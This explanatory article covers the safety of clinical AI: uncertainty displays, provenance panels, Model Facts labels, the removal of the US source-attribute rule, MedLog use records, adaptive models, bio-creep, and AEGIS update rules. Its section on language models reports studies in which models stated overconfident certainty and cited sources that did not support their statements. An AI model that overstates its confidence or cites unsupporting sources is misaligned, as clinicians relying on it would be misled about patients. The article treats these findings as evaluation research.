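For a detector that answers yes or no, a category or a flag seems most practical because an answer set adds so little. An answer set is more useful when there are many possible diagnoses and the next step is to rule some out. For a risk that a doctor and patient will discuss, a percentage is the natural choice, with the interval available if they want it. Riley and colleagues do not want doctors to give every patient the interval by default, since some find it distressing or confusing.

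A category also hides the limits that somebody chose in advance to define it. Fang and colleagues found that looser limits for red led to more unnecessary reviews and a smaller gain in accuracy, so a vendor that sets the same limits for every hospital will get them wrong for some. Kompa and colleagues would avoid the main drawback of a flag by still letting the clinician see the withheld prediction.

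*CURE-AI*, a framework for designing these displays, proposes that the software also indicate what to do about the uncertainty. The display could request a missing blood test, for example, or suggest checking again later if the patient's condition is inherently variable. This is appealing, but the software would have to identify the cause of its uncertainty, and most systems produce only one combined score. Whether any of these displays improve clinicians' decisions is a separate question.

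### Confidence from language models

A language model will give a confidence level for almost any answer if asked. But "90% sure" is generated text like the rest of the answer, and nothing about how the model produces it ensures that nine in ten such answers are right. Researchers can check how many are right in the same way they check a risk model's calibration.

In *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (2025), Omar and colleagues compared the stated confidence of 12 models with their accuracy on nearly 2,000 multiple-choice questions. The less accurate models tended to state higher confidence. Even GPT-4o, which was best at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones, was on average only about five percentage points more confident in the right ones. That difference is too small to be of much use to a doctor. Newer models have since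 replaced these and may do better, but exam questions with one correct option are an easier test than a real consultation.

There are two common alternatives to asking the model how sure it is. One is to use the probabilities it assigned to the words of its answer, but many hosted products don't provide these, and a correct diagnosis can get a low probability because it can be phrased in several ways. The other is to ask the model the same question several times and measure how often its answers agree. This resembles an ensemble and has the same weakness as the brain-bleed monitor, because a model that makes the same mistake every time will appear certain.

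Clinical notes are harder still, because one note contains dozens of separate claims. The clinician whose software recorded a father's psychiatric problems as the patient's own would have needed a warning on that sentence. A confidence score for the whole note would not have helped her. To recalibrate such warnings, a hospital would need many notes in which clinicians had marked each claim as right or wrong, and it would have to repeat the work whenever the supplier changed the model.

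## The case for showing where an output comes from

The reliability of an uncertainty display depends on the calculation behind it. The brain-bleed monitor, for example, would have shown green for some missed bleeds. Supporters of provenance want to give clinicians information that doesn't rely on a model's estimate of its own reliability. They would show which version of the model produced the output, which patients it was trained and tested on, when it was last validated, and what data it used for this patient, including how old the data were and what was missing.

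The clinician can compare these facts with what she already knows about the patient. She may know that he arrived from another hospital without most of his records, or that he belongs to a group the developers left out. She can't tell from a risk of 22% whether either fact matters. An interval around the 22% adds little, because it comes from the same training patients. She can't judge whether the model's test results apply to this patient unless she knows who the training patients were and what data the software used.

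### A panel for one sepsis score

Suppose a 31-year-old woman is on a maternity ward the day after a caesarean. A hypothetical sepsis model gives her a 22% risk, just above the alert threshold of 20%. A provenance panel beside the score might look like this:

| Line | What the panel shows | What it could change |
|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.2, in use here since 4 May | If her score jumped on the day of an update, the doctor would suspect the update |
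| Trained on | Adults on general wards at four hospitals, 2016 to 2021 | The doctor would rely less on the score for patients whom those wards rarely treat |
| Last validated | At this hospital in January; 15% of alerts were right | The doctor would examine her and order tests before deciding on antibiotics |
| Validated population | Outside: gave birth in the past six weeks | The doctor would use the maternity ward's own sepsis criteria |
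| Data used | Pulse and temperature 20 minutes old; white-cell count 14 hours old; lactate missing | The doctor would send new blood tests and then look at the score again |
| Drift alert | Open since Monday: white-cell counts shifted after the laboratory changed its analyser | The doctor would ask the laboratory whether the count is reliable |

For this woman, the validated population is probably the most important line. Healthy women often have a fast pulse and a high white-cell count just after giving birth, so a model trained without such patients could score a normal recovery as an infection. But the score may still be right, and sepsis after childbirth can kill, so the doctor should assess her by other means instead of dismissing the alert.

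Software can fill in that line only if the developers defined the population by items in the health record, such as age, ward and diagnosis. A patient can also meet every criterion and still be very unusual. The effective sample size described earlier would help in that case.

Noori and colleagues found direct evidence that the age of the data matters when they studied BEACON, a model that warns of circulatory and respiratory failure in the intensive care unit at Bern's university hospital. Among patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours, the predicted risk fell as the time since their last laboratory test increased from under 2 hours to over 22. Staff at the bedside could not see this pattern, and a doctor could have been reassured by a low score when no one had tested the patient's blood since the day before. Part of the effect may arise because doctors order fewer tests for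 patients who look stable, but these patients were about to deteriorate, so a low score was misleading whatever the cause.

The drift line is useful here because it names one input, as Clalit's alert did.

### The Model Facts label

Much of the panel's general information could come from a label written in advance. In 2020, Sendak and colleagues at Duke University proposed a one-page Model Facts label for clinicians, similar to the label on a medicine. Their example was Duke's own sepsis model. The label gives the model's name, version and last update, the outcome it predicts, its inputs, and where and when its training data were collected. It reports performance separately for each validation, so a reader can tell whether anyone has tested the model at another hospital. It also includes directions for use and warnings. One warning is against using the model in intensive care without further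 evaluation, because the developers hadn't trained or tested it there. The label also lists reasons to stop using the model, such as a large change in the data.

A model's label is the same for every patient. It can state that the model is not for intensive care, but the clinician has to notice when that restriction applies to her patient. It also becomes outdated unless someone revises it after each update and validation.

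PACS-AI, an open-source platform for running imaging models inside hospitals, requires every model to have such a label before it can reach clinical display. Its developers describe the platform in *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues, 2026). Each label covers the model's intended use, eligible population, known failure modes, calibration and date of last revalidation. It also breaks down performance by age, sex, race or ethnicity, and imaging protocol, and the platform keeps recalculating these figures.

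One of the platform's models, CathEF, shows why failure modes belong on a label. It uses X-ray video of the coronary arteries to estimate how well the heart pumps. In a test on 207 patients at two Canadian centres, it distinguished reduced pumping from normal pumping with an AUROC of 0.84, but it did worse when the blockage was in the right coronary artery. A cardiologist can see on the same video which artery is blocked, so if she knows about this weakness, she has a reason to order an ultrasound in those cases instead of relying on the estimate.

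Labels can also contain mistakes. An audit of the platform's models found that one Model Facts file listed the wrong type of scan and other models were missing files. None of these models had reached clinical display.

A hospital can also have software apply some of the rules on a label. On PACS-AI, each model comes with a machine-readable list of the scans it accepts. Between 6 June and 22 July 2026, the platform created 607 jobs for three angiography models at the Montreal Heart Institute. It rejected 92 of them before the model ran because their studies contained no images of the right type. The worklist shows a reason whenever a model does not run, so clinicians can see why a result is missing. This kind of check works even if no one reads the label, but only for conditions that software can verify.

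### The American label rule and its removal

For a short time, US certification rules required something similar of most hospital software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), a federal agency, certifies health-record systems, and hospitals need certified systems to take part in certain Medicare programmes. Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) cites survey data in which 99% of hospitals and 91% of physicians reported having a certified system in 2024.

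ONC's earlier rule, HTI-1, required developers of certified systems to provide "source attributes" for decision-support tools by the end of 2024. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists who developed and funded the tool, its release and revision dates, its intended and out-of-scope uses, descriptions of its training and test data, and whether it used demographic or social data. Predictive tools had 31 attributes in all, according to Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). These included known risks, validation, performance and plans for monitoring. Developers also had to manage the risks of their predictive tools.

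In its leaflet *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024), ONC urged clinicians to tell their leaders and software developers, "show me the source attributes!"

A year later, ONC proposed to end the requirement. The proposal, which appeared in the Federal Register (2025) on 29 December 2025 and was open for comment until 27 February 2026, would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revised seven, including the one that contained the model-card requirement. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* reports that the final rule, HTI-5, which ONC published on 28 October 2026, removes only 14 criteria because many commenters objected to removing the rest. The rule still ends the model-card requirement, so from 28 December 2026 developers no longer have to provide source attributes, let users access or modify them, or carry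 out the related risk management. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, includes monitoring for model drift among the duties that ended.

Developers can keep publishing labels, and hospitals can require them in contracts. Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports objections from hospitals and clinicians that this shifts the work of vetting AI onto them. A small hospital probably has less power to demand a label from a large vendor than a federal agency did. ONC also argued that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule, but Nonalgorithmic points out that the FDA does not review many of the decision-support tools in health records. ONC may return to AI oversight in its next rule, HTI-6, though it is unclear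 whether that would include new labels.

### MedLog's record of each use

A label describes a model in general, so it can't show which version scored a particular patient or what data the software had at the time. Noori and colleagues propose MedLog, a standard nine-field record that software would create every time a medical model runs.

| Field | What it records | For the woman on the maternity ward |
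|---|---|---|
| Header | Event number, server, and times when the software ran the model and fetched the data | Event 48213, run at 09:40 |
| Model | Model and version, with references to its model card and data sheet | Sepsis model, version 3.2 |
| User | The person or software that ran the model | Automatic hourly job |
| Target | The patient or other subject of the output | Her record number |
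| Inputs | The data or prompt, or a reference to large files such as scans | Pulse, temperature, white-cell count; no lactate |
| Internal artifacts | Uncertainty estimates, text the model retrieved, intermediate steps | How much each input contributed |
| Outputs | What the clinician or patient saw | 22% risk, with an alert |
| Outcomes | What staff did and what happened to the patient | Blood cultures taken; no infection found |
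| Feedback | Ratings and comments from users | "Normal after caesarean" |

The software sends the first five fields of the record when the model starts and adds the others as they become available, so a record exists even if the model crashes, and a result can be added weeks later. The internal artifacts are optional because they can take up a lot of storage. A hospital that leaves them out may be unable to reconstruct the uncertainty the model calculated, unless the clinician saw it too.

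A provenance panel could take the model version and inputs from this record and the training population from the linked model card. The drift line would have to come from the hospital's monitoring system. For the data line, the inputs have to include measurement times, because the laboratory may have produced a blood result many hours before the software fetched it.

The four pilots of MedLog ranged from 15 tetanus patients in Ho Chi Minh City to 791,319 patients in New York, where a model predicted who would attend appointments. In Bern, the system created 223,840 records for 212 patients in 114 days, or about 1,000 per patient. No clinician could read that many, but analysts can search them. Staff in Bern had complained that BEACON often sounded an alarm just after admission. The records confirmed that 16.5% of its alarms came within an hour of admission, at similar rates for patients who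 later deteriorated and those who stayed stable. Doctors are already at the bedside then, so the team stopped sending them alerts during that hour.

The outcomes field can also show how often people overrule a model. Nonalgorithmic describes Medicare's trial of AI in deciding whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the share rose to 84% after human review. These figures are public because the agency kept records, which a campaign group obtained through a lawsuit.

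The pilots are good evidence that hospitals can keep such records and use them to find problems. It is less clear that vendors would agree on one format. The records also contain identifiable patient data that hospitals have to protect. Noori and colleagues suggest recording detailed traces for only a sample of uses, chosen partly by risk, and limiting how long hospitals keep them.

### Links from a generated sentence to the chart

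A doctor who reads in an AI-written summary that a patient is allergic to penicillin needs to see the chart entry that the statement came from. The model's version and training data are of little help in checking a single statement. Usually, the software divides the chart into short passages, each with an identifier, and retrieves the ones that seem relevant. The language model writes its summary from these passages and attaches an identifier to each statement, and the software turns each identifier into a link. A tool that records consultations can instead link each statement to a moment in the recording.

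Such a link could have helped the clinician whose software confused a patient with his father. She could have clicked on the sentence and found what the patient had said. But the sentence looked like any other, so she would have needed some other reason to click.

The model may link a statement to a real passage that doesn't support it, or the passage may itself be wrong, perhaps because a doctor copied an old error into a new note. Links also can't reveal a diagnosis that the summary left out. Researchers therefore check whether each linked passage supports its statement, and separately whether every statement has support.

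In *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked language models common medical questions and checked each statement against the web pages the models cited. Even when GPT-4o could search the web, about 30% of its statements weren't supported by the sources it cited. This figure doesn't carry over to hospital tools, because newer models may do better and finding support in one patient's chart is a different task from finding it on the internet. But the study does show that models can cite sources that don't support their statements.

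In *Verifying Facts in Patient Care Documents Generated by Large Language Models Using Electronic Health Records*, Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) tested software that split summaries of real hospital stays into single statements, searched the patient's record for evidence, and checked whether the record supported each one. Its results matched clinicians' combined judgement up to about 93% of the time. That figure is encouraging for automatic checking, but it measures how well the software checks statements, not how often the links in a commercial product are right. Published figures for those links are scarce.

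Even a fairly accurate system would leave errors in most long notes. If 95% of links are right and a note has 40 of them, two will be wrong on average. If the errors are independent, the chance that every link is right is only about 13%.

### Whether clinicians read labels

The main practical objection to showing where an output comes from is that clinicians are busy and won't look. ONC relied on this objection when it removed the source attributes. According to National Law Review, the agency cited developers' reports that most clinical users did not engage with them. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* notes that the earlier proposal had cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility.

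The claim is plausible, although it comes from companies that had to pay to meet the requirement. But it is weak evidence against a panel like the one above. The rule let developers put the attributes behind a menu or an external link, so a doctor might have had to leave the patient's record to find them. The attributes were also the same for every patient, so a doctor who had read them once had little reason to look again. The federal rule did not require any of the lines most likely to change a decision about the woman on the maternity ward, which are about her and that day.

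There seems to be no independent count of how often clinicians open model labels, and no trial of whether a patient-specific provenance panel improves their decisions, although researchers have run trials of uncertainty displays. PACS-AI figures from the Montreal Heart Institute show that the number of procedures in which clinicians consulted a model's result rose from about 50 to about 110 a month over six months, and that users rated about 15% of the reports. These figures show interest in the results, but they are only indirectly relevant because a clinician can consult a result without opening its label.

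Nonalgorithmic accepts that few clinicians read labels at the bedside but argues that clinicians were never the main readers. A hospital's purchasing, governance and safety teams need the label to decide whether to buy a tool, and later to compare its performance with what the vendor promised. A large majority of public comments on the proposal opposed removing the label requirement, and some made this argument. The argument is a strong reason to keep labels, but it doesn't support showing all 31 attributes to clinicians at the bedside.

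The sensible compromise is probably to keep the full label for those teams and show the clinician only exceptions, such as a patient outside the validated population, a missing blood test or an open drift alert. Hospitals could test this fairly easily. MedLog's outcomes field can include the health-record system's log of what a user did after seeing an output, so a hospital that also logged clicks on the panel could count how often doctors opened it and how often they then ordered the missing test.

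## The case for letting models adapt within limits set in advance

The provenance panel for the woman on the maternity ward began with a version number, 3.2, so somebody must have decided that this version was good enough to replace 3.1. Monitoring can show that a model is out of date, and a label can warn clinicians, but the hospital still has an outdated model until someone changes it. Supporters of adaptation want manufacturers to plan those changes before release and to agree with the regulator on which changes they may make and what tests each must pass.

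### Which models learn after release

Developers can retrain a model on a hospital's new patients and give everyone the updated version, as in the New York study of COVID-19 survival. A system can also tune itself to one patient, so two people who bought the same product have different settings a month later.

Some automated insulin systems tune themselves in this way. A sensor measures glucose every five minutes and an algorithm adjusts the pump's dose. A fixed formula could do that without learning, but these systems also learn from the user's data. The iLet Bionic Pancreas starts with only the user's weight, then changes its own dosing parameters according to how the user's glucose responds. The Omnipod 5 updates its estimate of the user's daily insulin needs at each pod change, about every three days.

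Adaptive brain stimulation mostly follows a fixed rule and doesn't learn. Medtronic's system for Parkinson's disease, which the FDA approved in 2025, measures a brain rhythm linked to symptoms and raises or lowers the current as the rhythm changes. A clinician sets the thresholds and the range of the current, and these stay the same until the next programming visit.

Some digital health apps learn online, meaning they update while people are using them. In a trial by Trella, Murphy and colleagues, the Oralytics app decided twice a day whether to send each person a prompt about brushing their teeth. Each week it used data from all participants to re-estimate how much the prompts helped, and the new estimates changed who got a prompt the following week.

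These are exceptions. Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) write in *AEGIS* that manufacturers generally lock their devices after authorisation, although Lee et al. (2026) describe medical AI as a learning system and no longer a fixed device. Newsbeast, a Greek news site, quotes *AEGIS*'s corresponding author, Farhad Abtahi, as saying that most AI devices do not learn from new data and that every improvement requires retraining and validation.

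### The case for adapting and the case for locking

The best argument for letting models adapt is that a locked model's performance can still change. In Western Australia, regular retraining nearly halved the error in bed forecasts compared with leaving the model locked. A model also has the least data at release. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) points out that developers can get a much more representative sample of patients only after deployment, and a locked model can't use it.

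For imaging, the case for letting models adapt still rests partly on a forecast that their performance will decline. According to *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024), many products have been on the market for only a few years and have not yet shown a critical decline. But many vendors already collect new cases from the hospitals that use their products, so they could retrain their models when a decline comes.

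The best argument for locking a model is that every figure on the label still describes the model in use. A cardiologist who has learned that CathEF does worse when the blockage is in the right coronary artery can keep relying on that knowledge. After an update, the weakness may have gone or moved to another artery, and she has to relearn where the model does worse. Locking also lets investigators rerun the same model on the same data if a patient is harmed.

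How much locking a model protects patients depends on what its tests measured. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for registered trials and publications on every AI device that the FDA had cleared up to December 2025. Only three devices had studies of outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. For nearly all the others, locking preserves the accuracy that was measured, but no one knows whether the device helps patients. This weakens the case for locking but does little to support adaptation, because an update that has passed only an accuracy test hasn't been shown to help patients either.

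A self-tuning system can offer some of the same assurance as a locked one if researchers test the learning rule itself. In a 2022 trial by the Bionic Pancreas Research Group, 326 people with type 1 diabetes used either the iLet, a self-tuning insulin pump, or their usual care for 13 weeks. Average glycated haemoglobin, a measure of blood sugar over recent months, fell from 7.9% to 7.3% with the iLet and stayed at 7.7% with usual care. The pump kept adapting during the trial, so the result applies to the product as people use it. But the result is an average, so it can't guarantee that any one user's pump will arrive at good settings.

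For models that developers retrain, the choice seems to depend on whether labels arrive faster than the patient population changes. A hospital learns within days whether a patient had sepsis, so it can test an update on recent patients. For a model that predicts cancer recurrence within five years, the newest complete labels come from people treated five years ago, so an update that passes a test on them may already be out of date.

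### How learning can make a model worse

An adaptive model can depart from its validated behaviour even if the patients stay the same, for example by learning from data that its own actions have shaped. Suppose patients with a certain pattern of vital signs have a 40% risk of sepsis, and the model alerts on everyone above 25%. Doctors treat these patients early, and only 20% develop sepsis. A model retrained on these records learns that the pattern carries a 20% risk, so it stops alerting. The early treatment stops too, and the risk returns to 40%. The next retraining would correct the mistake, but only after more patients had developed sepsis.

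Developers can include the treatment as an input, so that the model learns what happens with and without it. This works poorly if doctors treat almost everyone who gets an alert, because few untreated patients are left to learn from. Oralytics avoided the problem by keeping the chance of a prompt between 20% and 80% for everyone, so the algorithm could always compare outcomes with and without a prompt. Nobody could withhold antibiotics at random in the same way. Feng and colleagues describe a similar problem with a blood test for early cancer. Its results change what patients and doctors do, so the true accuracy of a later version may be impossible to measure.

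Retraining can also make a model worse at recognising rare conditions. Suppose a hospital retrains on the last 60 days of records, which cover 3,000 patients, and a dangerous condition affects one patient in 2,000. The data would contain 1.5 cases on average, with a 22% chance of containing none. Overall accuracy would barely change if the model could no longer recognise the condition. Keeping all the old records solves this problem, but the model then adjusts more slowly to new treatments, and any faulty records stay in the training data.

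A system that tunes itself to one patient has far less data and can mistake chance for a pattern. Suppose a person needs 40 units of insulin a day on average, with a standard deviation of 8 units between days. An average over three days is typically off by about 4.6 units, and an average over two weeks by about 2.1, but the longer average responds more slowly when the person falls ill. Faulty equipment is a worse problem than noise. If a tube leaks, the insulin seems to have stopped working, and an algorithm that learns to give more could overdose the person once the tube has been replaced. Developers can reduce both risks by starting with settings for the average patient and adjusting them to the individual only as evidence builds up.

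### Small losses that add up

A series of updates can produce an unacceptable model even if each update passes its test. Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 90%, and the rule says that a new version may be at most 2 percentage points worse than the version it replaces. Five updates could each lower the sensitivity by 2 points and pass, leaving it at 80%. If the rule instead compared each update with the original 90%, the second would fail because the sensitivity would have fallen to 86%.

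Drug researchers call this bio-creep. It can happen when a company shows that a new drug is not much worse than an existing one, and the next company then uses the new drug as its standard. Feng and colleagues argue that the danger is greater for software, because manufacturers can propose changes faster and more often. A manufacturer may simplify a model to make it cheaper, or fit it too closely to its training data. It may also have commercial reasons to change a product without improving it, since competitors find it hard to compare their own products with one that keeps changing.

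Bio-creep can occur even when every update must improve on some measure. Feng and colleagues studied a rule that accepts an update if neither sensitivity nor specificity falls by more than 5 points and at least one of them improves. In their first simulation, each proposed model was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, alternating between the two. Each step passes the rule, but both measures are 1.25 points lower after two steps and 6.25 points lower after ten. When the rule compared each proposal only with the latest approved model, both measures ended well below where they started.

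In the second simulation, the proposed models improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between getting worse and getting better every ten rounds. The worst policy this time was comparing each proposal only with the first model. Once the approved model was much better than the first, a poor proposal could still beat the first, so this policy performed much like approving everything. Comparing with the latest model gave the best average performance. A fixed reference therefore keeps a model from falling far below its starting point but doesn't protect later improvements.

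Feng and colleagues propose comparing each update with every version approved so far and limiting the expected number of bad approvals in any window of rounds. In their simulations, the limit was 0.2 per 15 rounds. Each proposed update uses up part of that allowance, and the manufacturer gets it back when the proposal drops out of the window. In a more lenient policy, the manufacturer also regains some by proving that a model is better than the previous benchmark. Both policies controlled bio-creep without blocking many good updates.

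The guarantees assume a constant population, which is a serious limitation because population change is the main reason to update. Feng and colleagues say the method can be adjusted if patients change but the ranking of the models stays the same. If the ranking keeps changing, they consider it difficult even to define a bad approval, because a version that looks worse this month may be better next month.

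### What a change control plan contains

In 2019, the FDA first proposed letting manufacturers make agreed changes without a new review, but it gave no specific design for the tests. Its current guidance dates from August 2025. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan when it first applies to sell the device, and according to Afdideh and colleagues, it can do this on all three main routes to the American market. The plan has three parts, shown here for a hypothetical sepsis model.

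| Part of the plan | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The changes the manufacturer intends to make | Retrain twice a year on adults from general wards, with the same inputs |
| Modification protocol | How it will collect data, retrain, test and release | Test on 4,000 patients kept out of training; release only if sensitivity is within 2 points of the original and of the best version since |
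| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, and how the manufacturer will control them | Retraining could weaken the model on rare infections, so the test reports them separately |

The manufacturer would need a new submission to use the model on children or to release an update that had failed the test.

The guidance is not legally binding, and Afdideh and colleagues object that it doesn't specify which metrics and thresholds should be used to decide whether to update a model. A plan therefore prevents losses from accumulating only if the manufacturer chooses a suitable reference. American law does set a fixed reference for comparisons between products. A manufacturer can get a new device cleared by showing that it is equivalent to an older one, but since 2022 it has had to use the version of the older device that existed before any changes under the older device's plan.

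The European counterpart is Article 43(4) of the AI Act. A high-risk AI system normally needs a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the legal requirements, after any substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn after release, a change is not substantial if the provider planned it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. The Act's general definition of a substantial modification also excludes changes that the provider planned in that assessment, which should help manufacturers that periodically retrain a locked model.

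Article 43(4) of the AI Act gives a manufacturer less than an American plan does, because medical devices in the EU must also comply with the Medical Devices Regulation, which has its own rules on changes. Afdideh and colleagues conclude that no EU law currently offers an equivalent of the FDA's plan. They also find it unclear where a substantial modification begins, although European bodies have started to issue joint guidance. In Britain, the MHRA has included these plans among the case studies of its AI Airlock, a programme for testing regulatory ideas with manufacturers (*Phase 2 Candidate Case Studies for publication*).

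### How AEGIS decides on an update

AEGIS is an attempt to turn such a plan into rules that software can apply. Researchers at the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm published it in *npj Digital Medicine* in October 2026. It uses three datasets. The training set grows as new patients arrive. The "golden" set is fixed and never used for training, so every version of the model is tested on the same data. The "drifting" set is the latest batch of patients, which the software checks for change before adding it to the training set.

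After each retraining, AEGIS makes one of four decisions about the new version. It checks the conditions in order and stops at the first one that applies. These are the limits for the sepsis model:

| Decision | Condition |
|---|---|
| Reject | Sensitivity on the golden set is below 65% |
| Clinical review | Sensitivity is below 66%, specificity is below 60%, or sensitivity is more than 1.5 points below the first approved version |
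| Conditional approval | The drift score is between 0.30 and 0.70 |
| Approve | None of the above |

The drift score is the share of the 34 monitored inputs whose distribution has changed significantly, according to the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test described earlier. Conditional approval means the hospital can use the new version with extra monitoring.

A separate alarm goes off if the version already in use has a sensitivity on the latest patients that is below 65% or clearly lower than on the golden set, or if the drift score is above 0.90. AEGIS can therefore approve a new version while warning about the old one. It can also reject the new version while the alarm is on, which leaves the hospital with no version it can trust. The limits have a gap, since a drift score of 0.80 is too high for conditional approval but too low to set off the alarm.

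### Eleven rounds with a sepsis model

Afdideh and colleagues tried this on public intensive-care data. The golden set had 4,067 patients from one hospital, Hospital A, and the first model was trained on another 8,134. The first five updates used ordinary batches from the same hospital. The researchers designed the later batches to produce particular decisions and describe how in a preprint from March 2026.

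| Round | New data | Sensitivity | Specificity | Drift score | Decision | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | First model | 72.3% | 93.3% | 0 | Approve | No |
| 1–5 | About 1,600 patients a round from Hospital A | 74.2–75.3% | 92.6–93.2% | 0 | Approve | No |
| 6 | Half from Hospital A, half from Hospital B | 80.9% | 88.1% | 0.41 | Conditional approval | No |
| 7 | 3,000 from Hospital A | 70.2% | 95.0% | 0 | Clinical review | No |
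| 8 | 100 with extremely distorted values | 69.7% | 95.6% | 1.00 | Approve | Yes |
| 9 | 3,000 from Hospital A | 82.4% | 85.6% | 0.03 | Approve | No |
| 10 | 25,000 with false labels and added noise | 42.8% | 99.9% | 1.00 | Reject | Yes |

The result was eight approvals, one conditional approval, one clinical review and one rejection. The rejection came in round 10, when sensitivity fell to 42.8%, below the 65% floor. A system with only that floor would also have rejected round 10 but would have approved everything else.

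In round 7, the update's sensitivity of 70.2% was well above the floor but 2.1 points below the first version's, which served as the fixed reference, so AEGIS sent the update to clinicians. If sepsis was as common in the golden set as in the first training set, 2.1 points is only seven or eight patients. A real plan would need a statistical test for this comparison, and the researchers recommend one for smaller samples.

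Round 8 is harder to defend. Sensitivity was lower still, 2.6 points below the first version, yet AEGIS approved the update because it defers the comparison with the fixed reference when the alarm is on. Afdideh and colleagues argue that a risk from the old version makes it more urgent to release the new one. That is reasonable if the new version does better on the patients who set off the alarm. But the golden set contained no such patients, so the approval didn't show that it does, and deferring the comparison removed the protection against accumulated loss during an emergency.

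The model's AUROC stayed between 0.91 and 0.92 in all 11 rounds, so even the rejected version ranked patients almost as well as the first. According to the preprint, the software chose a new decision threshold after each retraining, aiming for a sensitivity of 75% in the training data. False labels in round 10 probably led it to set the threshold far too high. The rejection was right, because at that threshold the model missed more than half of sepsis cases, which is dangerous. But the hospital might have recovered most of the lost sensitivity by resetting the threshold, without another retraining.

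AEGIS also kept the 25,000 corrupted records. The published design includes expert review before new data enter the training set, but the simulation added every batch regardless of the decision. After round 10, the corrupted records made up just over half of the training data, so the next version would have learned from them too. Rejecting an update therefore has to include removing the bad data behind it from the training set.

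Since the researchers built the batches to trigger each decision, the simulation confirms that the rules work as written. It can't show how often real drift would trigger those decisions or whether they would help patients. The model also used measurements from each patient's whole stay in intensive care, including those taken after sepsis began, so it was not predicting sepsis in advance. The researchers assumed the labels were reliable, apart from the ones they falsified. The drift score also can't detect concept drift.

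One test did use a real difference, between Hospitals A and B. The drift score passed 0.30 for 11% of Hospital B's batches of 200 patients and for all of its batches of 500. Hospital A's 100 batches produced no false alarms at any size. But the average score for Hospital B rose from 0.04 with 25 patients to 0.54 with 1,000. The score depends partly on the number of patients in the batch, so a limit of 0.30 is much stricter for a large hospital than for a small one.

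### A moving reference in the brain-tumour test

The second AEGIS experiment used real scans throughout. The model outlined brain tumours on MRI, and its score, from 0 to 1, measured how well its outline overlapped with an expert's. The golden set was 200 scans of patients who had already had treatment. Here an update had to score at least 0.676 and at least match the last approved version.

As the training set grew from 600 to 1,350 scans, the score rose from 0.690 to 0.742 and AEGIS approved five versions in a row. By then the researchers had begun to add scans from before surgery. AEGIS rejected the next five versions, which scored 0.723, 0.714, 0.706, 0.707 and 0.698.

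Afdideh and colleagues also checked what would have happened if the rule had tolerated a small loss. Once the tolerance passed about 0.019, the rule would have approved the first of the five versions and made it the new reference. The next version was only 0.009 worse than that reference, so it would have passed too, as would the rest. The score would have fallen by 0.044 in total, more than twice the tolerance, but stayed above the floor of 0.676. This is an example of bio-creep with real images, starting from a loss that looks harmless.

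But the rejected versions may not have been worse for the hospital. On the incoming batches of scans from before surgery, the score rose from 0.836, before the model had trained on any such scans, to 0.931. Some of the rise may be due to easier scans, since the batches differed. Still, the model was probably improving on the new kind of patient while getting worse on the kind in the golden set. If the hospital now mainly saw patients before surgery, the fixed test would have kept a better model from them. The golden set needs updating when the patients change, and the manufacturer should then test the old and new versions of the model on both the old and new golden sets, or it will lose track of accumulated losses in performance.

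The alarm in this experiment was much too sensitive. It went off in the third round because the score on the latest batch had dropped from 0.748 to 0.745. Scores varied so much from scan to scan that the average of 200 is uncertain by about 0.02, so a drop of 0.003 is too small to indicate a real change.

### Fallback rules for models that learn online

A manufacturer that releases two versions a year has time to test each one. An insulin pump or a prompting app may change its parameters every few days or after every reading, so the tests have to be automatic, and the system needs a rule for what to do when one fails.

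The mildest fallback is to stop learning and continue with the last parameters that passed. This suits a fault in the new data, such as one caused by a broken connection. Oralytics did this when an update failed, and if the software couldn't calculate personal probabilities, it used one the researchers had fixed in advance. If the faulty data have already changed the parameters, the system has to return to an earlier set, which it can do only if it has stored one. The last resort is to switch to a simple rule that doesn't depend on learning. Insulin pumps usually return to a preset rate when they lose contact with the glucose sensor, and a brain stimulator can give constant stimulation.

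An earlier version is a poor fallback if the patient has really changed. Someone who has started taking steroids needs more insulin, and going back to last month's settings would undo a correct adjustment. Software may not be able to tell the effect of steroids from a leaking tube, because both raise glucose, so it should prompt the user to check the tube before it learns from the high readings.

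Limits on how far the parameters can move are useful too, but a limit on each update still lets small changes accumulate, as a moving reference does. If a pump may raise its background dose by 5% at each update, ten updates can raise it by 63%. The manufacturer should also limit the total change from the starting dose, for example to 30%, and require a clinician to approve anything beyond that.

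## Does a drift alert mean the model is doing worse?

A hospital usually retrains or withdraws a model because a monitor issued an alert. If the monitor compares recent patients with earlier ones, it may have detected a change that doesn't affect the model's accuracy. If it compares predictions with outcomes, the outcomes may have changed because doctors acted on the predictions. Researchers have tested the first possibility on chest X-rays and explored the second mostly in simulations.

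### COVID-19 in 239,235 chest X-rays

The arrival of COVID-19 is a good test for a drift monitor because radiologists could see the change on the images. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) studied 239,235 chest X-rays from 78,542 patients at a hospital group in Mississauga, Ontario, between 2016 and 2020. A neural network checked each image for 14 findings. The researchers repeatedly compared 500 recent images with 500 from an earlier period, leaving a month between the two. They measured the difference using maximum mean discrepancy, applied to a compressed version of each image combined with the network's outputs.

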